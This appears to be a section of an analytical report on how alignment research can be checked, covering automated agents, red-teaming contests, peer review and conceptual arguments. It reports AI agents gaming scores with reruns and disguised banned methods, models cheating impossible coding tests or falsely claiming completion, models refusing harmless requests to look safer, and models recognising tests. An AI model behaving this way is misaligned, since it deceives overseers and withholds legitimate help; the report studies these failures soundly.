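*Empirical alignment research* is alignment work whose claims people can test by experiments on existing AI systems. Lean can verify that a theorem about debate follows from its assumptions, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a training method makes a particular model lie less often. Some of this research needs hardly any human judgement, because a computer can score a new training method overnight. Testing a claim about why a model misbehaves usually needs much more human judgement.

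### Training methods judged by a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested how well scoring works when the contributors are AI systems. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each failure, they took a small open model that had the problem and asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to remove the problem by training the model.

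Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, picked a method, and wrote a short paper describing it. The system froze this paper before training began, so the agent couldn't change its reasoning to suit the result. Training then took about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that most AI training uses, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated

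closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions (multiply the n fractions together and take the nth root). A method that failed to improve even one benchmark therefore scored zero overall.

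Several safeguards made it harder to get a good score without a good method. Before training, an AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with the paper. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks but never saw the test questions. The scoring program also disqualified a method if the trained model became clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Each failure also had a *held-out test*, a measurement that organisers keep from contributors to check whether a good score reflects real improvement. The agents had no permission to read the files containing it.

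The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten failures. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They improved behaviour on almost every failure when tested with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, excluding GPUs, while one human proposal would cost up to $1,200. The agents did about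 as well in 30 runs that started from a human proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The humans couldn't revise their proposals after submitting them, while the agents could learn from every result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high, and the best of four, roughly the number of human proposals per failure, would be about one too high. The held-out test is a fresh measurement, so it is good evidence that the agents' methods work. It doesn't remove the bias from the comparison with humans, because that comparison used the benchmarks the agents had been trying to improve on.

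### What the scoring took to build

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Scoring each one took almost no human time, so c_v in the inequality was close to zero, although the setup cost S was not.

Other researchers had built most of the benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues inspected each one by hand, reading about 25 questions and 25 model responses before accepting it. They used between 40 and 60 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, which suggests 2,000 to 3,000 items. At two minutes an item, that is 70 to 100 hours, not counting the benchmarks they rejected. They also had to find a suitable model for each failure. A model that scored above 0.9 on a benchmark had too little room to improve, and one below 0.05 might be unable to do the task. Then they had to write an audit scenario and a marking scheme for every failure, build the monitors, and secure the held-out data.

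Suppose, for illustration, that all of this took 1,000 hours. That is less than 40 minutes for each of the 1,601 methods. But this project needed only one good method per failure, so N was ten and each good method took 100 hours of setup. Those 100 hours could still be worthwhile if an organiser would need longer to fix deception alone.

The setup also has to be redone as models improve, because a benchmark stops being useful once models can solve it easily, and somebody then has to choose new tasks. Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, by contrast, will still be usable in twenty years.

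### A contest with automatic judges

Attacks on AI systems are even better suited to automatic checking, because one success is enough to show that a weakness exists. Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system break its rules so that its developers can fix the weakness. The company Gray Swan (2025) reports that one of its public red-teaming contests drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in a month, and 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Checking them all by hand, at one minute each, would have taken 30,000 hours. AI judges gave the first verdicts instead, and participants could appeal to staff at the UK AI Security Institute. The prizes came to $171,800, or about $2.77 per successful attempt.

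Gray Swan's summary doesn't give the number of appeals, so the staff time spent on judging is hard to estimate. Participants have a reason to appeal when a judge rejects a real success, but not when a judge wrongly awards them a prize. Appeals therefore raise s, the chance that good work gets through, without reducing false acceptances. The research paper on the contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), describes a partial remedy, which was to run a stricter AI judge over the successes before using any of them in a benchmark.

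Organisers can also get participants to do some of the sorting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which participants could make unlimited attempts and choose which to submit for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634, and succeeded 8,648 times. Successes made up about 3% of attempts and nearly 13% of submissions.

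The automatic judges check only whether an attempt worked. Software can easily remove exact copies, but two successes that look different may exploit the same weakness. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes an earlier security contest of the same name, in which teams looked for bugs in one another's programs. Software judged the bug reports, but the organisers had to decide by hand whether a fix dealt with a single defect, since several reports might describe the same one. This took more of their time than any other task during the contest.

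### How a score fails as a check

Contributors who know how they will be scored will work on the score, like Barzel's rope maker, who strengthens only the end that buyers test. Chen and colleagues showed that this can happen without cheating. They gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others for the same failure it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so on one of them the model got worse. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, which trained and scored 453 methods. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the winners' average change on the measures they had not been scored on was close to zero.

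A model can also look safe by refusing to help. In a week-long run, agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The top-scoring submission reached 48.0, against 21.6 for the eventual winner, but the scoring program disqualified it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. The same problem accounted for 69 of the 73 disqualifications. The organisers had added this check in advance because they knew refusing more is the easiest way to look safer. Without the check, they would have picked a less helpful model.

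The winner only just passed the check, as one would expect after hundreds of attempts to get the highest score the rules allow. The checks on general ability in the main experiments were also rather loose. Each used only 200 to 300 questions, so it could miss a drop of around 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Noise could explain any one of these drops, but probably not all ten.

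Outright cheating was rarer. A monitor that read the agents' records afterwards flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. Others had copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to disguise a banned plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun. The monitor may have missed some, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

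A held-out test would have exposed the methods that worked on only one benchmark, but it becomes less reliable each time somebody uses it to make a choice. If organisers compare ten methods on the held-out test and keep the best, the winner's score is again partly luck. Chen and colleagues used the test this way to select methods for further testing, so they relied on Petri for the final result. Contributors who learn their held-out score after every attempt can also start to optimise for it.

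The held-out test may also resemble the public benchmarks too closely. For power seeking, it consisted of different games from the same collection of text adventures the agents were already working on. A method could do well on both without changing how a model behaves when it manages someone's email. The held-out test for prompt injection was more demanding, because it moved from ordinary text to a model using software tools.

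When a hidden test disagrees with the public one, organisers may not know what to do. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents in which the public and hidden rankings agreed poorly on one of the two tracks. Organisers then know that something is wrong with at least one ranking, but it may be the hidden one, since the hidden test is also just a sample of tasks.

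Keeping a test secret from the contributor does not help if the trained model can recognise that it is being tested. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who passed drug tests while doping. A model that passes may be safe, or it may be good at hiding what it does. In their larger runs, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models show more awareness of being tested, but this catches only models that give some sign of that awareness.

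### Findings that no single score settles

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it, separating work they can judge by a score from ordinary scientific findings. Chen and colleagues report several findings of the second kind. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the Petri audit as the winner, scoring 5.4 against 5.7 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5. The top methods may have adapted to quirks of the benchmarks, or they may have been better but the audit was too noisy to show it. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures and leave the question open.

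They also tested which parts of their system mattered. When agents could no longer read one another's results, their best score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% of the gap to 17.1%, but when agents lost internet access and kept a prepared survey of the literature, it rose to 29.4%. It would be odd if internet access were that harmful. Each version had only one run, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these gaps. A run of 150 methods takes about 75 GPU-hours of training, so ten runs of each of the four versions would take about 3,000. Settling one claim about why the system works therefore takes far more computing than scoring one of its methods, which takes minutes.

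Repeating an experiment is not enough to check an explanation of why a model misbehaves. One of the human proposals concerned Gemma-2-2B, a small model that answers a neutral question correctly but contradicts itself under pressure, such as when the user offers a reward for a different answer. Under the proposed explanation, the model still represents the right answer internally, but the pressure keeps it from giving it. As evidence, the proposal cited an experiment by Irpan and colleagues (2025), who copied the model's internal activity from a neutral prompt into its processing of a pressured one and found that its resistance to pressure rose from 49% to 86%.

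To check this explanation, a researcher would first repeat the experiment, preferably with new questions, and then look for other causes of the result. The copied activity might contain the right answer, in which case the experiment would succeed even if the pressured model had lost the answer completely. To test that, the researcher could copy activity from a neutral prompt about a different question. If this also helped, the transferred answer couldn't fully explain the result.

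The checker should also test a prediction of the explanation that nobody has examined yet. If the model still holds the right answer under pressure, it should be possible to train a simple program to read that answer from the model's internal activity while the model gives a different one. The agents' best method for deception started from much the same explanation and worked, but its success is limited evidence for the explanation because training a model to repeat its neutral answers could make it more honest even if the explanation is wrong.

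Most available figures on time and expense are for repeating the experiment, and they come from machine learning in general. *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science* (2025) cites a study in which a researcher took 33 hours to reproduce one paper. That study stopped at 40 hours, so a paper that needed longer would have counted as a failure. AI can be faster, and in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), twelve runs took between 1.2 and 13 hours each, although repeated runs on the same paper differed by about a factor of two. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports spending about $140 per paper on AI models, not including GPU time, to turn 36 papers into packages that others can re-run more easily.

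These results may not extend to every experiment. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce claims from 100 machine-learning papers, and they did worse on papers that needed more computing. In the most computing-intensive group, only one of 48 attempts reproduced its claim, although the agents used just 6.2% of the computing time available to them. *RECLAIM* suggests that these papers are more complicated to reproduce because they more often require a full training run. An organiser who rejected the claims from the 47 failed attempts would probably discard a lot of good work.

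Suppose, with invented figures, that a finding took 500 hours to produce and takes 33 to repeat. The ratio is 0.066, so by the plain form of the test an open call saves time if more than about 7% of submissions are good. If the organisers also spend 60 hours on each of two rival explanations and 60 on a new prediction, checking takes 213 hours, and an open call saves time only if more than about 43% of submissions are good. The organisers can lower the average checking time by repeating the experiment first and dropping any finding that fails, which works well if most bad findings fail at that stage.

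Other contributors can do much of this work. If the organisers state in advance which result would count against a finding, contributors who don't know each other can run the experiment and compare their results, much as BOINC compares results from different volunteers' computers. The organisers still have to decide whether anyone has thought of the right alternative explanation.

### What peer review catches

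Scientists usually rely on a much less demanding check, in which a few reviewers read the paper and judge whether its evidence supports its claims, mostly without repeating any of the work. If four reviewers spend four hours each on a paper that took 500 hours to produce, checking takes 16 hours, or about 3% of the production time. This figure doesn't account for the reviewers' error rate, so it looks more favourable for the test than it should.

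NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has measured part of it twice. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (2015) gives the decisions on 166 papers:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) calculates that two committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 23.5% of the papers they accepted. Cohen's kappa for the table is about 0.33, close to the 0.31 for annotators judging harm to disabled people in *DisaBench*.

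The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. As in the first experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run a second time. So review had not become noticeably worse, even though the field had grown greatly. The paper's analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, which is a problem for a project that hopes to pick out a few excellent contributions.

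Disagreement between the committees doesn't show which was right. In their 2021 analysis of the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citations seven years later. The scores didn't correlate with citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but this conclusion matches the table, where a paper rejected by one committee had about an 82% chance of being rejected by the other.

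The table also allows rough estimates of the terms in the inequality. Suppose that papers are either good or bad, that the committees err independently, and that each accepts 10% of bad papers. The 2014 figures then fit a share of good papers, p, of about 0.29 and a chance of accepting a good one, s, of about 0.66. About 27% of accepted papers would be bad. At 16 hours of reviewing per submission, each good accepted paper would take about 84 hours of reviewing, still far below 500. But each would come with 0.37 bad ones, so the saving would disappear if the average bad paper wasted more than about 1,100 hours, roughly what three researchers would lose by spending nine weeks following up a false result.

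### Tests that are too slow, too costly or too dangerous

Sometimes the decisive experiment is easy to describe, but nobody can run it in time. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. A project can accept such work provisionally and withhold part of the payment until the result is known. This takes few extra hours of organiser time, so verification looks easy under the inequality, but the result comes too late for an organiser who has to decide this month whether to release a model.

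A task can also seem harder to check than it is because the attempts at it are so poor. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research-reproduction task to 12 AI models from a three-year period. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, but later models got close enough for such a check to be useful.

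Other tests would give a quick answer if somebody could pay for them. The week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model used twelve agents with eight GPUs each, or about 16,000 GPU-hours in total and 47 per submission. Rare failures are also expensive to rule out. To be 95% confident that a model's failure rate per trial is no higher than r, an organiser needs about 3/r trials without a failure, which is three million trials for a rate of one in a million. Cheaper computing helps, so expensive tests may become practical much sooner than slow or dangerous ones.

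In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note written for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, Charlie Griffin argues that researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

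Research on making AI more capable gets fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. An idea may be hard to judge on its own, but eventually it either improves a benchmark or a company's profits, or it doesn't. For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safe alternatives include asking human reviewers whether the research looks good, but an AI system could learn to satisfy them with research that is wrong. Capabilities research could still produce a dangerous system, but Griffin argues that getting feedback on it is less dangerous, so AI might speed it up before it speeds up alignment research.

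Some evidence suggests that safe tests can be more direct than this implies. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Developers could repeat this with each new generation and correct their methods as they go.

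How reassuring that is depends on whether the dangerous failures appear in a milder form first. If they do, experiments on today's models are useful preparation for later ones. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only in more capable models, or be so minor in weaker ones that nobody has built a benchmark for them. An organiser who receives a method for preventing such a failure has no score to check and no safe experiment to run, and can only judge the argument that the method will work.

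## Whether judging conceptual work is as hard as producing it

An argument belongs to *conceptual research* if neither experiment nor formal proof can yet settle it. People can judge such an argument only by thinking about it and debating it with one another. Whether an open call for conceptual research saves the organisers time depends on how long judging the submissions takes and how often the judgments are wrong, and alignment researchers disagree about both.

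### Three ways of judging research

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research into three groups by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a precise measurement improved, which is all that Chen and colleagues' leaderboard required. In normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this group because people have reliable ways to tell whether a proof is right. In conceptual research, mainly philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate in his examples, people can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it.

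The definition of conceptual research depends on how people check an idea, regardless of how they came up with it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance in the everyday sense, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because it made testable predictions. Ordinary experiments need conceptual thinking too. Two laboratories can try to measure the same quantity and get different numbers, each perfectly repeatable, because one of them is measuring something else. Somebody has to think of that possibility, but an experiment can then test it.

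Several kinds of alignment research have no such test. They include threat models (accounts of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm), accounts of agency (what it means for a system to have goals of its own) and safety cases (structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use). A safety case may cite hundreds of experiments, but somebody still has to judge whether together they support its conclusion. Carlsmith also treats the choice of a formal definition as conceptual work, even when Lean can check every theorem that uses it.

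Some conceptual work becomes testable later. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, AI systems couldn't argue well enough for a proper test. Researchers can now run debates between models, and Carlsmith thinks the proposal would have counted as empirical research if it had appeared after this became possible. He thinks the important question is whether a test exists by the time somebody has to decide.

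Carlsmith thinks people have made progress in philosophy and similar fields but have a weak record of judging such work, because disagreements are common and last a long time. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky says that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano. Yudkowsky thinks they are both honest, and people still couldn't tell who was right. This is one participant's account of a long argument, and some readers may have stuck with the person they already trusted. But it should discourage an organiser who hoped to settle the question by reading both sides carefully.

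### The case that judging is easier

People often judge things they could not do or make themselves. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, uses examples like these in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) to argue that evaluation is generally easier than generation. He allows some exceptions. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. But he claims the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

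The sports and smartphone examples don't support that last claim very well. Checking the score of a match or trying out a phone isn't much like judging an argument about an AI system that nobody has built.

Leike's argument about criticism is more relevant. A programmer may miss a bug when reading a long program, but can confirm it quickly if somebody else names the faulty line and an input that makes it fail. Leike reports an experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries. Some summaries were written by an AI model, some were written by people, and some contained a subtle flaw that a person had added deliberately. People found more flaws in all three kinds when they could read criticisms written by an AI model. Leike described the effect as fairly small at that stage. A summary is also much easier to compare with its original text than a threat model is with the future.

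Criticism can work the same way for essays. A reader might miss a shift in a word's meaning but could confirm it in minutes once another reader had pointed it out. Organisers could then aim to accept only work without flaws that they would recognise if somebody showed them. AI could supply much of the criticism, as in proposals for scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone.

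Carlsmith mentions a more general reason for optimism. Anyone who thinks human researchers could solve the alignment problem without AI must also think that people can recognise a solution. Researchers judge their own ideas as they work, so producing a good argument already involves a lot of judging. It would be odd if a reader needed far longer than the author to become equally confident in it.

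The reader does have some disadvantages, though. The author remembers which assumptions felt doubtful and which earlier versions failed. Authors can also keep to ideas they understand, as a commenter points out in the discussion of Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), while readers have to assess whatever they are given.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote that post to explain where he thinks he and Christiano disagree. By his account, Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy, and therefore expects people to be able to delegate alignment research to AI. This is Wentworth's best guess at a view he disagrees with. A reader of the post thought Christiano was making a more modest claim, that evaluating something usually takes less work than producing something equally complicated. That claim could be true even if checking is hard in absolute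 terms.

### Never accepting a bad proposal

Leike separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at judging alignment proposals than at producing them. The strong claim is that people can tell all good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If the strong claim were true, developers could train an AI system on human approval and trust the alignment research it produced. Leike thinks the strong claim is probably false, but he is not certain it will be false for the first AI systems that can do useful alignment research.

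In terms of the inequality, the strong claim is that f, the chance of accepting a bad submission, is zero, though s, the chance of accepting a good one, may be low. Leike argues that rejecting good proposals matters less than accepting bad ones, because an AI system can use more computing power to produce others. This holds only if the organisers don't have to read them all.

The weak claim is roughly that c_v is lower than c_o, but that alone does not make an open call worthwhile. In the invented essay project, judging an essay took less than a tenth as long as writing one, yet the call could still take more of the organisers' time than it saved. Much of the argument between researchers is about whether judging is easier at all, but the organisers of a project that accepts essays from strangers need to know how much easier it is and how often the judges are wrong.

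Leike describes a way to measure evaluators' mistakes. Someone adds a subtle flaw to a real piece of work, and each evaluator looks for the flaw in either the original or the altered version, without knowing which they have. Organisers could do this with essays to compare ways of reviewing them. An audience member at Leike's talk pointed out that evaluators might notice that someone had altered the text without understanding what was wrong with it. Added flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. And nobody can deliberately add a kind of flaw that the whole field has failed to recognise, so the test probably underestimates f.

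### A program that halts

Other researchers reject even the idea that checking is usually easier. The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a short counterexample. A program halts if it doesn't run forever. Anyone can write one that halts, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But no general method can determine for every program whether it halts.

The post responds to the intuition, drawn from computer science, that checking is generally easier than solving. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. This doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

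Everyday examples may have the same bias. Companies are more likely to outsource a job when they can tell whether it was done well, so most outsourced jobs are easy to check. We can infer little from them about how easy it is to check jobs that companies keep in-house, or that nobody has found a way to delegate.

Several replies to the halting example object that the producer chooses what to submit. If you ask for a program that halts and receive one you can't follow, you can send it back and ask for a simpler one. You could even refuse any program that contains a loop or recursion, since every program without them halts. This rule would reject many good programs but never accept a bad one, so s would be low and f would be zero.

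A producer can also make work easier to check by supplying evidence with it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but finding them from their product can take an enormous amount of computing. A claim that a huge number is the product of two primes may therefore be very hard to check. If the producer includes the primes, a computer can check the claim almost immediately.

These replies seem right about programs. The halting example is a problem mainly for a checker who must judge every submission correctly, whereas organisers can reject work because they can't follow it. They can require essays to define their terms and list their assumptions, and return any that don't.

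But no rule for essays is as reliable as the rule against loops, because a short, clear argument can still be wrong. Strict requirements can also exclude the work that organisers most want. Many websites restrict the format users can write in, because it is hard to be sure that ordinary web code is harmless. They lose little by this, since most users only want to post text and pictures. If organisers reject every argument about superhuman AI that is not obviously correct, they may reject all the arguments they receive.

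Another objection in the discussion is that an adversary could search for programs that seem acceptable but are not. One participant answers that a hidden trick usually becomes obvious when somebody points it out. This participant cites entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful, and says that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. A critic replies that if some tricks remained hard to recognise even after an explanation, people would rarely know that they had met one. The critic considers juries a better comparison because jurors hear each lawyer attack the other's case and still often reach unreliable verdicts. But juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions from the court, so this is weak evidence too.

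The optimists' reply also leaves a gap that matters for safety, because confirming a particular flaw is usually quick but confirming that no flaws remain is much harder. An author can fix five problems that critics have found without knowing whether there is a sixth. For a patch, organisers can often accept that uncertainty and fix the sixth problem later. They may not be able to do so if the argument is the main reason for releasing a dangerous AI system.

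### Properties that a buyer does not know to check

Wentworth's own argument begins with the things in his house. He believes that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a fault he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Companies have little reason to fix these faults because buyers don't know to look for them.

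People can tell in a shop whether a chair feels comfortable, but one that puts their neck at a bad angle may not make it sore for weeks, and even then they may not blame the chair. Wentworth expects delegated alignment research to have similar problems. The people who ask for it don't fully understand what they want or which details matter, so they could accept work that is poor in ways they never thought to check. A better reviewer would help only if they knew what to look for.

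Readers of the post made some good objections. A buyer who can't judge every feature of a refrigerator would still do far worse by trying to build one. One reader also reported that researching popular products mostly revealed good features they hadn't noticed. Both points support the weak claim. But they don't help much if the buyer misses the property that makes an AI system safe, because a flawed system could then be worse than none.

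Neither side has measured how common hidden faults are. Wentworth says his view is testable, but that a test would take a lot of work because somebody would have to research many different things in depth. He is extremely confident that Christiano is wrong about checking, but still thinks there is a real chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work to AI. So the disagreement about checking does not fully settle whether people should try to delegate.

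An example from the same discussion shows that even the final result may not reveal who did good work. A company has 100 workers, who each make one part of an expensive product. If one part is wrong, the whole product fails. When it fails, the worker who made a connector can't tell without a long investigation whether the connector caused the failure. An AI company whose safety case depended on 100 arguments would have the same problem after an accident. If nothing went wrong, it would know even less, because a bad argument does no visible harm until a situation arises where it matters.

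### Mistakes that reviewers tend to miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute develop this worry into a detailed argument about AI systems that do alignment research. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy if it does not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can reliably say whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down exactly what makes something look like one.

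A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* is more difficult, because it has no clear criteria and human judgement about it is "systematically flawed". Systematic flaws are a bigger problem than disagreement, because a vote doesn't correct mistakes that reviewers share. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Individual physicists judged the idea badly for decades, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led the field to abandon it.

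In their account, alignment research involves at least two important tasks of this kind. One is deciding what a measurement implies about safety. Since the most direct test of a very capable AI system would be too dangerous, researchers measure something else, such as how honestly it answers questions, and have to judge how much the result reveals. The other is combining many such results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

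Both tasks become harder if contributors learn from reviewers' approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all bad essays contain a factual error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and the other half rely on a hidden assumption, which they catch 20% of the time. Out of 100 bad essays, reviewers accept 5 of the first kind and 40 of the second, so f, the share of bad essays accepted, is 0.45. Contributors learn from rejections to check their facts, but they rarely hear about the hidden assumption. Eventually every bad essay relies on a hidden assumption, and f rises to 0.8. There may be fewer bad essays, but reviewers catch a much smaller share of them, even though they are as careful as before.

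Bowkis and colleagues expect this effect to be strong when developers train an AI system on human feedback, because training will remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. The result is similar to that of Barzel's rope maker, except that an AI system could learn to do this without intending to deceive.

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Suppose organisers initially think there is a 50% chance that the next system is scheming, then read ten papers that each report a result twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

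Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. The organisers give this theory a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the results provide no evidence about scheming. The chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, roughly fifty times the first estimate. An eleventh paper that relied on the same theory would hardly change that estimate.

Kohli could measure shared errors among AI models by comparing their answers with known correct ones, but nobody has correct answers to check ten papers about a future AI system against. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, for instance when two papers use the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues think others will remain unknown. Organisers could ask an AI agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer connections to consider, but they would then have to trust the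 agent's judgement.

Most of this is argument, and the measurements that Bowkis and colleagues cite support only part of it. On impossible coding tasks, the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Models therefore produced misleading work, but these figures don't show whether careful reviewers would have missed it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are fairly easy to catch now, but they expect this to change as AI agents take on work that is harder to verify.

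### Whether other sciences have the same problem

Researchers in other fields also struggle to tell which research is valuable. The forum post *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* argues that alignment is less unusual than people think. A biologist can't run a clinical trial for every idea about Alzheimer's disease, and it may take many years to show that a new treatment works. Neuroscientists complain that they have plenty of data and too little theory. Even researchers working to make AI more capable can pick a benchmark that makes their method look good but has little to do with useful performance.

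According to the post, alignment research is unusually hard to judge only at the last step, which is whether it helps people build superintelligence safely. Reviewers can judge whether a paper is technically correct about as well as they can in other fields, and they can see whether it leads to further research. For example, work on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, has clearly started a new area of research, though nobody yet knows whether it will prevent a catastrophe.

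This is a good reply to anyone who thinks alignment research is impossible to evaluate. It also gives some reason to expect help from outside alignment research, because companies that want AI to do biology or physics will have to teach it to do research that is hard to judge. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about empirical alignment research, but he is less optimistic about conceptual work, since biologists and physicists can usually rely on experiments in the end.

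The reply is weakest for the contributions this kind of open call would attract. According to *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, reviewers can tell whether a tool is useful given the assumptions and threat model that a group of researchers already accepts. When a stranger submits a new threat model, reviewers have to decide whether to accept its assumptions. Counting later papers doesn't settle this, because a community can spend years citing its own work on a problem that doesn't matter, as the post itself mentions.

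Bowkis and colleagues also agree that other sciences make serious errors of judgement, but they think these sciences progress because later experiments and practical failures expose the errors. In alignment, a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. This problem is much more serious when deciding whether to release a system than when deciding which essays to publish. An organiser can publish a doubtful essay, invite criticism and change course later, provided nobody has treated publication as proof that the argument is right.

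### Human volunteers and AI researchers

Some of these problems affect anyone who submits conceptual work, and others come mainly from how developers build and train AI systems. The column on AI researchers follows Bowkis and colleagues, and the one on volunteers applies their reasoning to an open call.

| Problem | Human volunteers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No clear criteria, and reviewers who share the same blind spots | Yes | Yes |
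| Papers that share assumptions and methods | Yes | Yes |
| Work that aims at approval | Somewhat, through prizes and reputation | More strongly, through training |
| Errors from identical training | Only if they consult the same AI model | Yes |
| Mistakes unlike those people make | Rarely | Yes |
| Too much work to read carefully | In a large open call | Yes |
| Arguments that no person can follow | Rarely | Possibly, from very capable systems |

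An AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues think a human researcher would be unlikely to do this. The mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but reviewers may not look for it, because they have learned from working with colleagues to look for other mistakes.

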